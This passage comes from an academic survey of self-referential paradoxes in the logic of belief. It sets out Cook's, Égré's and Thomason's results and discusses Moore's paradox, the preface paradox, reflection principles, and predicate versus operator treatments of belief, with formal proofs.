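| Cook's second | If the agent does not believe φ, it believes that it does not. | ¬B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜¬B⌜φ⌝⌝ | Yes |
| Égré's | If the agent believes φ, it believes that it does. | B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜B⌜φ⌝⌝ | Yes |

Under the first principle, the agent may overlook things, but whenever it believes that it lacks a belief, it does lack that belief. Cook's proof, in the notation used here, is as follows.

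1. λ ↔ ¬B⌜λ⌝ (diagonal lemma)
2. B⌜λ ↔ ¬B⌜λ⌝⌝ (necessitation)
3. B⌜λ⌝ ↔ B⌜¬B⌜λ⌝⌝ (closure, from 2)
4. B⌜λ⌝ → ¬B⌜λ⌝ (from 3 and Cook's first principle)
5. ¬B⌜λ⌝ (from 4)
6. B⌜¬B⌜λ⌝⌝ (necessitation, from 5)
7. B⌜λ⌝ (from 3 and 6), which contradicts line 5.

Cook notes that this proof does not assume consistency. But Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, shows that the first principle already implies consistency. If an agent's beliefs are closed under logical consequence and contradict each other, the agent believes everything, including both "0 = 0" and "I do not believe that 0 = 0". By the first principle, the second belief implies that the agent does not believe that 0 = 0, which contradicts the first.

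Cook leaves the proof for the second principle to the reader, with the hint that it needs consistency. The proof reuses lines 1 to 3. If the agent did not believe λ, it would believe that it did not believe λ, and so by line 3 it would believe λ. The agent therefore believes λ, and by line 3 it also believes that it does not believe λ. Since we have proved B⌜λ⌝, the agent also believes B⌜λ⌝ by necessitation. Its beliefs are then contradictory, which the assumption of consistency forbids. Without that assumption we get a result like Thomason's, in which the agent believes every sentence but the theory describing it is consistent.

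*A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (Ghari 2014) restates Égré's paradox as a theorem about theories that include Peano arithmetic, and notes that such results also hold for Robinson arithmetic. We can prove the theorem by changing one step of Cook's first proof. Suppose the agent believes λ. By introspection it believes that it believes λ, and by line 3 it believes that it does not believe λ. Consistency rules this out, so the agent does not believe λ, which is line 5. The rest of the proof is the same.

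The paradox depends on belief in one's own consistency. Ghari cites a result by the logician Craig Smoryński about K4, the modal logic with closure, necessitation and positive introspection. K4 stays consistent if we add self-referential sentences, and the theorems that do not use the new sentences are exactly those of GL, the logic of provability. For example, Peano arithmetic, with provability in the role of belief, is introspective but does not prove its own consistency.

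Cook tentatively concludes that we always have some false beliefs about what we do not believe, and that we always lack some beliefs without realising it. The first part is too strong. The earlier agent, which believes arithmetic and believes that it is closed and consistent, satisfies closure, consistency and necessitation. All its beliefs are true, so it is never wrong when it believes that it lacks a belief. But it cannot believe that it is never wrong about this. If it did, it could repeat lines 3 to 5 in its own reasoning, conclude that it does not believe λ, and then infer λ.

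Cook's first principle is that the agent is never peculiar. Smullyan finds it "a bit sad" that believing this about oneself can make it false. Confidence in one's own infallibility is conceit, but he thinks it perfectly reasonable to assume that one is not peculiar, and he doubts that a real person could be peculiar.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that there is something wrong with believing "The sun is shining, but I don't believe that it is", even though that sentence could easily be true. An agent that believes both λ and "I do not believe λ" has a belief of this kind.

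Rieger asks which principle would rule out Moorean beliefs. Positive introspection and consistency together are enough. If Ann believes that the sun is shining and that she does not believe it, introspection gives her the belief that she does believe it, so her beliefs are contradictory. Rieger finds this explanation unsatisfying because a Moorean belief seems irrational, while a weakness in introspection seems more like bad eyesight.

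Cook's first principle, which is weaker, is enough. It directly rules out believing something while believing that one does not believe it. It also rules out the other form of Moore's sentence, "The sun is shining and I believe that it is not." An agent that believes this sentence and believes itself consistent will infer that it does not believe the sun is shining, which brings back the first form. Rieger calls the resulting logic K5c. Like KD45, it treats belief as an operator.

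Rieger also defends Cook's first principle without appealing to introspection. In a background logic that assumes only closure, necessitation and consistency, a sentence is *Moorean* if it is consistent but cannot be true if the agent believes it. Rieger proves that an extension of this logic rules out belief in any Moorean sentence if and only if it contains Cook's first principle. An agent that violates the principle will have a false belief whatever the world is like.

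One of Smullyan's puzzles uses a statement equivalent to a Moorean sentence. A theology student asks whether God exists, and the professor replies, "God exists if and only if you don't correctly believe that He does." Believing something correctly means believing it when it is true. If God did not exist, the student could not correctly believe that He did, so the professor's statement would be false. The statement is therefore true exactly when God exists and the student does not believe it. Smullyan proves that a student whose beliefs are closed cannot correctly believe the statement, because believing it would commit the student to believing that God exists, which would make the statement false.

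Rieger admits that K5c may be too weak. "It's raining, but I don't believe that I believe it's raining" also sounds irrational, but K5c allows it because it can be true even if the speaker believes it. Positive introspection and consistency together would exclude it, because an agent that believed it would believe that it is raining, and two steps of introspection would then lead to a contradiction. The sentence therefore gives positive introspection some support that the original Moore sentence does not. Rieger rejects negative introspection, by contrast, because it makes the agent conceited, and a fallible agent ought to be aware that it is fallible.

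K5c is consistent in Rieger's language, which has no self-referential sentences, but Cook's proof applies once the language has λ. So replacing positive introspection with the weakest principle that prevents Moorean beliefs does not avoid the paradox. An agent can be free of Moorean beliefs, but it cannot also believe everything that follows from its being free of them.

### Perlis's static and dynamic theories

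Perlis thinks the trouble comes from treating belief as timeless, as his example of the agent with exactly two beliefs suggests. He wants to separate beliefs that should change from those that should not. If Ann comes to believe that it is raining, she should give up "I do not believe that it is raining". But she should not have to give up a general belief about how she reasons, such as the belief that she draws the consequences of what she believes. Perlis calls a theory *dynamic* if its general claims about belief tend to survive small additions like this one, and *static* if they do not. He offers this as a guide, not an exact definition.

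Perlis's main example of a static notion is provability. Suppose Ann's beliefs are the theorems of a consistent theory S, and B is the arithmetical formula for provability in S. Ann then adds the axiom "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". S did not already prove this, by Löb's theorem, and the enlarged theory is consistent if S proves only truths. In Perlis's words, Ann now has "a faithful picture of what it was, not what it is", because B allows proofs to use only the axioms of S and so does not cover what she can prove with the new axiom.

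His static theory, STAT, accepts this limitation. Perlis starts with any consistent theory that can express substitution in a suitably restricted way and has no belief predicate. He proves that we can consistently add predicates for truth, belief and knowledge. Belief is provability, and knowledge is true belief. The truth predicate obeys a weaker rule than Tarski's, so it can apply to sentences about truth without contradiction. Belief is closed and positively introspective, and necessitation holds for it. What the agent knows is true, but the agent does not in general believe that its beliefs are true.

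STAT works well for ordinary sentences. For example, if C is "the cat is on the mat", STAT proves that the agent knows "either I know C or I do not know C". For a sentence like λ, it proves that the agent believes "λ or not λ", but not that the agent knows it.

The dynamic theory, DYNA, is for beliefs that cannot be modelled as provability. The computer scientist Robert Moore had described someone who concludes that he has no elder brother because he would believe it if he had one. Perlis considers the converse. Someone with no elder brother might reasonably believe "If I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one." This is an instance of believed soundness for a sentence the person does not believe, so Löb's theorem rules it out if belief is provability in a consistent theory.

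Perlis proves that we can consistently add any number of such beliefs, as long as they are about sentences that do not contain B. A consistent theory S of the same kind, without a belief predicate, is true in some structure. We can read B⌜φ⌝ as "φ is a sentence of the original language and is true in this structure". Both B⌜φ⌝ → φ and φ → B⌜φ⌝ are then true for sentences of that language, so we can add any of these conditionals. We can also add B⌜φ⌝ for every theorem φ of S. But the agent's introspection stops after one step, because the theorem does not give it the belief that it believes that it believes φ.

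Perlis wants a theory that proves φ exactly when it proves B⌜φ⌝ and contains many conditionals like the one about the brother. He shows that no consistent theory of this kind can also prove ¬B⌜φ⌝ whenever it does not prove φ. If such a theory proved λ, it would prove both B⌜λ⌝ and ¬B⌜λ⌝. If it did not prove λ, it would prove ¬B⌜λ⌝, and therefore λ.

He left open whether his more modest combination is possible for even one conditional B⌜φ⌝ → φ where the theory does not prove φ. The earlier agent that believes Q and its own consistency shows that it is possible. That agent believes "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" without believing 0 = 1. It is introspective, so it believes B⌜φ⌝ whenever it believes φ. All its beliefs are true, so it believes B⌜φ⌝ only when it believes φ. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the agent does not believe that it is closed.

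Neither of Perlis's theories mentions time, and he says that DYNA is not meant for an agent reasoning in real time. But suppose Ann's card included a time and read "Ann does not believe at noon the sentence on this card." If she reaches her conclusion at one minute past noon, she can safely believe the sentence, because she did not believe it at noon. This helps with beliefs she has explicitly formed but not with ideal belief, since the beliefs she had at noon already committed her to the conclusion, however long she took to reach it.

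Dates also don't help with sentences about all times. Smullyan's native says "You will *never* believe that I am a knight", and Smullyan reads B as "believes at some time". The proof then works as before, provided that closure holds across times, meaning that if Ann believes φ → ψ on Monday and φ on Tuesday, she eventually believes ψ. This is reasonable if she never gives up a belief, but if she has abandoned φ → ψ by Tuesday, she has no reason to draw the conclusion.

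## The premise that a believer thinks its own beliefs true

A closed, introspective agent can believe arithmetic and stay consistent if it does not also believe "if I believe λ, then λ". But an agent that does not think its own beliefs true seems not to hold them fully. The two main arguments that an ideal believer should think its own beliefs true come from Moore's paradox and from what it takes to accept a theory.

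### The argument from Moore's paradox

To deny "if I believe φ, then φ" is to think "I believe φ, but φ is false", which is one of Moore's absurd sentences. Van Fraassen (2022), in *A Landscape of Logics Beyond the Deduction Theorem (and Moore's Paradox)*, traces believed soundness to this absurdity. Thomason, Cross and Jaakko Hintikka, a founder of the modern logic of belief, all appealed to Moore's paradox to support it. The reasoning is roughly that whatever I believe, I believe to be true. So I believe "if I believe φ, then φ", and therefore do not believe its opposite, "I believe φ, but φ is false".

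The premise is true but too weak. It concerns only sentences I believe, and for any such sentence p, the conditional "if I believe p, then p" follows logically from p. For other sentences, Moore's paradox shows at most that I should not deny the conditional, and I can avoid denying it by having no opinion about it.

A closed agent accepts the conditional if it believes φ, and also if it believes that it doesn't believe φ. So Ann can withhold the conditional only if she doesn't believe φ and doesn't realize that she doesn't. This is unusual with everyday opinions. If you ask Ann whether she thinks it is raining in Lima, she will say she has no idea, so she knows she doesn't believe it and accepts the conditional.

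With ideal belief, it is quite normal to doubt that if one believes something, it is true. Suppose Ann is one chapter from the end of a detective novel. The clues she has accepted may commit her to the butler's guilt, but she can't tell whether they do, and she may have misread a clue. She can then reasonably doubt that if her beliefs commit her to the butler's guilt, the butler is guilty.

In *Ramsey + Moore = God* (2007), Chalmers and Hájek show how one might try to get from not denying the conditional to accepting it, using a test for conditionals suggested by Frank Ramsey. On a common version of the test, "if p, then q" is acceptable to you if and only if you would accept q if you accepted p and considered q. Suppose Ann accepts "I believe that it is raining" and considers whether it is raining. If she said no, she would have a Moorean belief, and Chalmers and Hájek think that suspending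 judgement would be irrational for similar reasons. So she should say yes, and by the test "if I believe that it is raining, it is raining" is acceptable to her. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence.

But the test also makes "if it is raining, I believe that it is raining" acceptable. According to the test, then, rational people should consider themselves both infallible and omniscient. Chalmers and Hájek conclude that this version of the test is wrong. They mention another version that avoids the problem. In that version, a conditional is acceptable if its consequent is very probable given its antecedent. Ann can then accept the conditional for rain, about which she is rarely wrong, and reject it for the results of horse races.

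Leitgeb (2011), in *God − Moore = Ramsey (A Reply to Chalmers and Hájek)*, thinks the Ramsey test doesn't need probabilities if you apply it by working out what follows when you *suppose* p, rather than what you would think if you accepted p. The difference matters for a conditional such as "If my business partner is cheating on me, I will never know it." You can suppose that your partner is cheating without your knowledge, but you cannot accept that he is cheating and remain unaware of it. Williams (2012), in *Moore-paradoxical belief, conscious belief and the epistemic Ramsey test*, agrees that the original test is faulty, but rejects the claim that someone who applies it must have Moorean beliefs to avoid thinking themselves omniscient or infallible.

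On any of these views, someone who accepts "I believe φ" should accept φ. But this does not imply that they should accept "if I believe φ, then φ" before they have any view about whether they believe φ.

### Fallibility and the preface

The obvious objection to believed soundness is that people make mistakes and know it. David Makinson turned this into a paradox in 1965. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. In the preface she writes that the book no doubt contains errors, since all her earlier books did. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but the statements and the remark in the preface cannot all be true.

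The preface paradox challenges deductive closure even without assuming believed soundness. If the book's statements are φ₁, …, φₙ, an author whose beliefs are deductively closed also believes their conjunction. This contradicts the preface whether or not she believes in general that her beliefs are true. Someone who thinks the author's beliefs are fine as they stand should therefore reject deductive closure.

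Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, denies that such authors have inconsistent beliefs. He relies on sensitivism, the theory that what a person believes depends partly on which possibilities they are taking seriously. On this view, an author ignores the possibility of mistakes while writing the book but takes it seriously while writing the preface, and for the moment no longer believes every statement in the book outright. If Clarke is right, the preface gives no example of someone who rationally believes a list of claims and also believes that the list contains a mistake.

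A fallible agent can withhold belief in "if I believe φ, then φ" wherever it might be wrong about φ, without going so far as to believe, as in the preface paradox, that some of its beliefs are false. Thomason's agent must believe "if I believe φ, then φ" for every φ. Smullyan called such an agent *conceited*.

Many logicians draw a stronger lesson from Löb's theorem: a consistent reasoner that knows it is closed and introspective can accept "if I believe p, then p" only when it already believes p. A fallible but sensible person might doubt this conditional for horse races and accept it for sums. Under Löb's theorem, the reasoner cannot accept it for any sum it has not yet settled, even if the conditional is true and well supported and the reasoner never makes an error.

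### Accepting a theory and accepting its soundness

Someone who accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic but shrugs when asked whether its theorems are true seems confused. The *implicit commitment thesis*, which the philosopher Walter Dean named and criticised, is that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory S is thereby committed to further statements that S does not prove. The usual candidates are *reflection principles*, which express the soundness of S more or less fully:

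- **Local reflection:** if S proves φ, then φ (a separate axiom for each sentence φ).
- **Uniform reflection:** for every number n, if S proves φ(n), then φ(n) (a separate axiom for each formula φ(x)).
- **Global reflection:** every sentence that S proves is true (a single axiom, which requires a truth predicate).

Local reflection has the same form as believed soundness, with "S proves" in place of "I believe". In *Reflecting on believability*, Głowacki and Łełyk (2024) note that "committed" has two readings in this debate. On Dean's reading, anyone who accepts S is obliged to accept the further statements, while on a weaker reading they are only entitled to accept them.

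Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) argues for local reflection when the axioms are mathematically certain, as he takes those of Robinson arithmetic to be, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. The first premise is that it is certain that if the axioms hold and φ is provable from them, then φ holds. The second is that if a conditional and its antecedent are both certain, so is its consequent. So if the axioms are certain, it is also certain that if φ is provable from them, then φ holds.

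Brauer doubts that the argument extends to theories that we merely have good reason to believe. The extension would require that justification for a set of axioms carry over to everything they in fact prove. Nobody could then justifiably believe an inconsistent theory, because they would also have justification for 0 = 1. That is too strict, since Gottlob Frege had good reasons for the axioms from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction in 1901. The argument therefore does not apply to most of what people believe, where worries about fallibility are most serious.

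*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a different route, which leads to uniform reflection. It uses two principles about commitment. One is that re-axiomatising a theory in a way that plainly leaves its theorems the same does not change its commitments. The other is that someone whose axioms plainly include φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is committed to "φ(x) for every x". The idea of the proof is easiest to see for local reflection. For each particular number n, S proves

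if n codes a proof of φ in S, then φ.

For each number n, S proves the sentence "if n codes a proof of φ in S, then φ". If n does code such a proof, S proves φ, and if it does not, S can check that it does not. We can therefore add all these sentences to the axioms of S without getting any new theorems. By the second principle, we are then committed to "for every n, if n codes a proof of φ in S, then φ", which is local reflection. S itself cannot in general take this last step from each number to all numbers.

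Dean objects that some theories are *epistemically stable*, meaning that there is a coherent reason for accepting them that gives no reason to accept anything they don't prove. *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* (Colclough 2024) discusses Dean's two examples. One is finitism, as William Tait analyses it. A finitist can accept each theorem of primitive recursive arithmetic, but lacks the general concept of a function and so cannot recognise the system as a whole. The other comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that Peano arithmetic proves exactly those truths that we can see from our grasp of the natural numbers alone. To see that Peano arithmetic is consistent, we also need the concept of proof.

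Brauer replies that the thesis applies only to theories that someone can recognise, under some description, as ones they accept, so the finitist is not a counterexample. He concedes that a creature that understood numbers but had no concept of proof would not be committed to reflection. Colclough seeks a compromise on which accepting Peano arithmetic commits us to new principles about truth, stated in a larger language, that prove no new arithmetical sentences. This would satisfy Isaacson, but the commitment would no longer include the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which is an arithmetical sentence. Thomason's believer does not lack the relevant concepts, since it has a predicate for its own beliefs and a name for every sentence.

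Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, raises the "overthinking objection" that accepting a reasonable theory might implicitly commit you to every sentence. One example is Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1", a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. Anyone who accepts this theory and local reflection for it must accept 0 = 1. Halbach does not exempt such theories from the implicit commitment thesis, because he thinks people must be able to tell whether the thesis applies to them. But it is hard to see why anyone would accept this theory as an account of the numbers, so the example works better as a warning about careless acceptance than as an objection to reflection.

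Halbach also wants a proof of soundness, while others argue that we are entitled to believe in it without one. In *On Reflection* (2021), Leon Horsten treats a theory's consistency as a presupposition of working with the theory, and holds that we may come to believe it without a proof, though he does not claim this for the stronger reflection principles. Halbach says he would not accept this move in a logic exam, and points out that logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating their rules of inference.

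### Van Fraassen's reply

Van Fraassen agrees that a rational believer avoids Moorean beliefs, but denies that it needs believed soundness to do so. His *self-transparent* believer is closed and consistent, and it believes that it believes φ exactly when it does believe φ. If it believed "I believe φ, but φ is false", it would believe that it believes φ, and so would believe both φ and ¬φ, which consistency rules out. If it believed "φ, but I don't believe φ", it would believe φ, and so would believe both that it believes φ and that it doesn't, which is also inconsistent.

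This believer can lack the belief "if I believe φ, then φ". Van Fraassen shows this with possible worlds, and three situations are enough:

1. The library is open, and Ann considers all three situations possible.
2. The library is shut, and Ann considers only situation 3 possible.
3. The library is open, and Ann considers only situation 3 possible.

In situation 1, Ann has no view about whether the library is open, and she cannot rule out being in situation 2, where she wrongly believes that it is. So in situation 1 she does not believe "if I believe that the library is open, it is open". She is self-transparent in all three situations.

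Van Fraassen replaces the conditional with a rule that lets the believer infer φ from "I believe φ", along with a rule for the opposite direction. Someone who accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion is in a Moorean position but has not contradicted themselves, because "I believe φ" and "φ is false" can both be true. Van Fraassen therefore separates two relations of consequence. A sentence follows logically from some premises if it is true whenever they are. It follows in the second sense if every self-transparent believer who believes the premises also believes it. In his original reply to Thomason, published in 2011, he called the result of ignoring the second kind of consequence pragmatic incoherence, as opposed to logical inconsistency.

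The new rules apply to what someone believes, not to what they merely suppose. Ordinarily, if we can infer ψ from φ, we can assume φ, derive ψ, and conclude "if φ, then ψ". The new rules don't allow this. If they did, we could argue that if it is raining in Peking, I believe that it is, and if it isn't, I believe that it isn't. It would follow that I have an opinion about the weather in Peking, but I may well not have one.

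The restriction blocks the first step of Ann's reasoning about the card. She began, "Suppose I believed the sentence on the card. My beliefs are true, so it would be true." She may infer "it is true" from "I believe it" only if she accepts that she believes it, but here she merely supposed that she did.

Van Fraassen says that his discussion carries over, with suitable changes, to a belief predicate. But he conceded in 2011 that Thomason's conclusion returns if the theorist identifies himself as the believer he is describing, even if he tries to be pragmatically coherent. Égré's paradox suggests one way this can happen. A theorist who describes someone else can say that this person is closed, introspective and consistent without implying that the person believes any of it. Once he adds "and that person is me", coherence requires him to believe whatever his theory states. This amounts to the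 rule of necessitation, which together with closure, introspection and consistency is inconsistent with arithmetic. The argument does not use believed soundness. The theorist could stop asserting that he is consistent, but consistency was what ruled out Moorean beliefs.

In the abstract of a later talk, *The Self, From a Logical Point of View*, van Fraassen (2014) asks whether we could avoid such difficulties by understanding ourselves as we understand natural systems, and warns that paradoxes may return there too.

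### Alexander's consistency theorem

An agent can be sound without believing that it is. Alexander makes this precise by dividing the axioms of a theory about an agent into *global* axioms, which the agent fully trusts, and *local* axioms, which are true but which the agent may not believe. Necessitation then applies only to sentences that we can prove without local axioms.

He proves that the following theory is consistent. He reads the predicate as "knows", but the proof works equally well for B.

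- The axioms of Peano arithmetic (global)
- B⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜ψ⌝) (global)
- B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜B⌜φ⌝⌝ (global)
- B⌜φ⌝ → φ (local)
- Necessitation, restricted as above

To prove this, Alexander builds a model. Let S contain all the global axioms, B⌜φ⌝ for every valid φ, and B⌜φ⌝ for every φ in S. In the model, the arithmetical symbols have their usual meanings, and B⌜φ⌝ means "φ follows from S".

1. The closure axioms are true, because whatever follows from consequences of S also follows from S.
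2. The introspection axioms are true. If φ follows from S, it follows from finitely many members s₁, …, sₙ. S contains B⌜s₁⌝, …, B⌜sₙ⌝, and also says that the agent believes the valid conditional leading from s₁, …, sₙ to φ. By the closure axioms, B⌜φ⌝ follows from S.
3. The other members of S are true as well. Those of the form B⌜φ⌝ are true because φ follows from S.
4. Since S contains only truths, whatever follows from it is true. So B⌜φ⌝ → φ is true for every φ.

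The agent in this model is closed, introspective and never wrong, and it believes that it is closed and introspective. By Löb's theorem, it believes "if I believe φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already believes. It is consistent but does not believe that it is consistent.

Montague's argument fails in this theory only at its last step. From λ ↔ ¬B⌜λ⌝ and the local axiom B⌜λ⌝ → λ, we can prove both ¬B⌜λ⌝ and λ. To reach a contradiction, we would have to infer B⌜λ⌝ by necessitation, but the rule does not apply because the proof of λ used a local axiom. Our theory of the agent therefore proves "λ, and the agent does not believe λ". We can say this about the agent, but if the agent said it of itself, it would be the Moorean "λ, but I do not believe λ". So the agent cannot coherently adopt the whole theory as a description of itself, which is van Fraassen's difficulty again.

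One objection is that knowledge is true by definition, so any knower should know that what it knows is true. Alexander answers with Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective mathematical knowledge. A mathematician may be convinced, perhaps on empirical grounds, that whatever she can prove is true, and still doubt that she can prove this. This answer works well if B means "can prove", but less well for ideal belief, because a conviction held on empirical grounds is still a belief.

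Alexander also applies the method to the surprise exam. Making the pupils' reliability a local axiom is not enough, since their argument leads to a contradiction even without that axiom. He therefore changes the announcement to "either you will not know the day beforehand, or what you know is contradictory". We know that the pupils' knowledge is consistent, so for us the new announcement means the same as the old one. The pupils cannot assume their own consistency, so they cannot rule out the last day. The result is consistent if the week has more than one day.

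In a further theorem that treats knowledge as an operator, he constructs a machine that knows only truths and knows its own program. He concludes that a truthful machine can know its own program or its own truthfulness, but not both. Timothy Carlson had earlier constructed a machine that knows that it is truthful and that it has some program, but doesn't know which program.

### Which kind of self-trust the theorem forbids

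By Thomason's theorem, a consistent agent that meets his other conditions cannot believe every instance of "if I believe φ, then φ". Such an agent also cannot hold the general belief "everything I believe is true" if it accepts, for each φ, that φ holds if φ is true, because it could then derive every instance.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose Ann has a truth predicate for purely arithmetical sentences, and believes "if I believe φ, then φ" for each of them. She can consistently add the belief "some arithmetical sentence that I believe is false". Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the conditionals, and we can make those true, along with her new belief, by interpreting B as true of just one sentence, a false arithmetical sentence that none of those conditionals is about. Ann's beliefs are therefore consistent, although they cannot all be true. So someone can consistently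 endorse each of their arithmetical beliefs individually and still believe, like the writer in the preface paradox, that at least one of them is false.

The theorem still allows us to move to a stronger theory that asserts the soundness of the old one. Let S be a theory, and let S₁ be S with local reflection for S added. S₁ proves that S is consistent, but it does not prove all of local reflection for S₁. Adding local reflection for S₁ gives S₂, and so on. As Halbach recounts, Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and combined all the finite stages into a further theory, from which the process can continue. Solomon Feferman later described reflection principles as engines for generating systems whose acceptability is implicit in accepting the first.

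Suppose Ann accepts S on Monday and S₁ on Tuesday. Let γ be a sentence equivalent to "S does not prove γ". On Tuesday she can follow Thomason's argument as far as believing both γ and "S does not prove γ". On Monday, her proof of γ would have been a proof in S, which would have made both beliefs false. But her proof on Tuesday is in S₁ and uses an axiom that S lacks, so both beliefs can be true.

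If everything in S is true, every later theory in the sequence is also true. But if S is merely consistent, S₁ may already be inconsistent, as Halbach's example shows.

Ideal belief is supposed to include everything an agent is committed to. If accepting a theory commits Ann to its soundness, her ideal beliefs already include all the later steps. They need not include their own soundness, because the implicit commitment thesis covers only theories that she can recognise as ones she accepts, and her ideal beliefs as a whole need not be such a theory. Brauer derives a similar limit for certainty. He argues that we cannot be certain, of any axiom system a computer could list, that it proves exactly the mathematically certain sentences. If we could, the system's consistency would also be certain, yet the system would not prove it. A defender of the thesis has to say something similar about Ann,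 that she cannot both describe all her commitments and recognise the description as her own. If she could, by the thesis she would have to believe in their soundness, and she would then believe everything.

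## Whether the result depends on sentences being what is believed

Ann can avoid Thomason's paradox by giving up closure, introspection or believed soundness, but giving up any of them has a drawback. Thomason thought she could keep all three. He attributed the paradox to the assumption that what she believes are sentences, because the same conditions are consistent when "Ann believes that" is an operator.

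### A believer in two worlds

A model with two possible worlds shows how the conditions can hold together. The library is shut in world 1 and open in world 2, and arithmetic is the same in both. Whichever world Ann is in, she considers only world 2 possible. So, on the usual possible-worlds reading of the operator, her beliefs in either world are exactly what is true in world 2.

She meets all of Thomason's conditions:

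- She believes Q and every logical truth, because they are true in world 2.
- If φ → ψ and φ are both true in world 2, so is ψ. Her beliefs are therefore closed.
- If φ is true in world 2, then Bφ is true in both worlds. In particular it is true in world 2, so she believes it.
- In world 2 she believes only truths, so Bφ → φ is true there for every φ. She therefore believes every conditional of this form.

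The other axioms of KD45 also hold. Suppose Ann is in world 1. She falsely believes that the library is open, and she also falsely believes "if I believe that the library is open, it is open". But her beliefs are consistent, since they are all true in world 2.

Thomason's proof needs a sentence that Ann believes to be equivalent to her not believing it. There is none here, because every sentence φ has the same truth value as Bφ in world 2. In world 1, "the library is shut" and "Ann does not believe that the library is shut" are both true, but Ann doesn't believe that they are equivalent.

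Arithmetic does not provide a λ, even though Ann believes every arithmetical truth, because the diagonal lemma applies to formulas with a gap for a number, whereas the operator B has a gap for a sentence. Suppose that some formula of this language were true in world 2 of exactly the codes of Ann's beliefs. The lemma would then give a sentence equivalent, in world 2, to Ann's not believing it, and we have just seen that there isn't one. So the language cannot express "x is the code of something Ann believes". The model is consistent, but its language cannot state general claims about Ann's beliefs using such a formula.

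### Giving a predicate the same limits

Each axiom schema of a modal logic covers only the sentences of that logic, but Montague and Thomason let the corresponding schemas for a predicate cover every sentence of a richer language. In *The Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* (1986), Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque translated modal logics into first-order theories with a belief predicate, replacing Bφ with B⌜φ⌝. They showed that these theories are consistent if the schemas cover only translated sentences.

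In the simplest case, a translated sentence applies B only to the names of other translated sentences. Written out in full, λ is "for every y, if y is the code of the diagonalisation of α, then ¬B(y)", which applies B to a variable. So λ is not a translated sentence, "if I believe λ, then λ" is not an instance of the restricted schema, and Thomason's proof stops at line 4.

It is enough to restrict believed soundness to translated sentences. Suppose an agent starts with Q and the conditional B⌜φ⌝ → φ for every translated φ. We build up its beliefs in the same stages as for the earlier agent that believed itself consistent, so they are closed and introspective for all sentences, including λ. To show that they are consistent, we interpret B(x) as "x is either a translated sentence that is true in world 2 or a sentence that is not a translated one", and give everything else the meaning it has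 in world 2. The starting beliefs are true on this interpretation. If φ is true, so is B⌜φ⌝, so all the later beliefs are also true, and 0 = 1 is not among them.

This agent believes sentences, and it trusts itself about everything that an operator logic could have expressed. Thomason's comparison between predicates and operators was unequal because his conditions on the predicate covered more than an operator logic can express. Schweizer (1992), in *A syntactical approach to modality*, reached a similar result for necessity. One of his systems limits the modal schemas to a sublanguage, and another limits what the language can express by arranging quotations in a hierarchy.

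Under the restriction, the agent is not guaranteed to believe "if I believe that one of my beliefs is false, then one of them is", because "one of my beliefs is false" applies B to a variable. Yet the main reason for using a predicate was to talk about beliefs in general. Perlis also asks for a justification of the restriction. He thinks that if some picture of belief makes the modal axioms plausible, it should support them for the full first-order language too, unless the picture itself contains a reason to restrict them. Avoiding a contradiction is not such a reason. But operator logic has no better reason for excluding the awkward sentences, since its grammar just leaves them out.

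### Giving an operator the same powers

Perlis gave a modal logic the means to talk about substitution and combined an operator with a truth predicate. An operator such as "Ann believes that" cannot apply directly to a variable x, but it can apply to "x is true", where x is the subject of the truth predicate.

Because of Tarski's theorem, Perlis's truth predicate obeys a weaker rule than True⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ. The rule is True⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ*, where φ* is φ with each part of the form ¬True⌜ψ⌝ replaced by True⌜¬ψ⌝. This rule is consistent in a first-order language, but Perlis proved that it becomes inconsistent when added to the modal logic S5, with the operator read as "knows". The same construction works for belief. Here d(x) denotes the code of the diagonalisation of x.

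1. Let R(x) be the formula ¬B True(d(x)), meaning "Ann does not believe that the diagonalisation of x is true".
2. Let ρ be the diagonalisation of R(x), which is the sentence ¬B True(d(⌜R⌝)). Then d(⌜R⌝) is the code of ρ itself.
3. True(d(⌜R⌝)) ↔ ρ. (The negation sign in ρ stands in front of B, not directly in front of True, so the replacement does not change ρ.)
4. B True(d(⌜R⌝)) ↔ Bρ. (necessitation and closure, from 3)
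5. ρ ↔ ¬Bρ. (from 2 and 4)

So ρ plays the same role for the operator as λ did for the predicate. Perlis finishes his proof as Montague does, using the principle that whatever is known is true. A referee pointed out that the proof never uses negative introspection, so it also applies to logics much weaker than S5. For belief, we can instead finish as Thomason does and conclude that Ann believes everything. In KD45 a contradiction follows even sooner, because necessitation turns line 5 into B(ρ ↔ ¬Bρ), and KD45 proves that nobody believes an equivalence of that form.

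A defender of operators will object to line 3. Perlis's rule was safe in a language without operators, but here a negation outside B affects True inside it, and the rule doesn't cover this case. The two-world model supports the objection. In both worlds Ann believes exactly what is true in world 2, so in world 2 ρ is true if and only if "ρ is true" is not. This is the liar paradox, and line 3 is false in world 2 however we interpret the truth predicate. We can therefore keep KD45 and blame the theory of truth.

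But treating belief as an operator keeps Ann from contradicting herself only by letting what she believes differ from what she believes to be true. If the truth predicate does not apply to ρ in world 2, she believes ρ and also believes that ρ is not true. If it does apply, she believes that ρ is true and also believes ¬ρ. Neither pair is a formal contradiction, but both are at least as odd as Moore's sentence about the sun.

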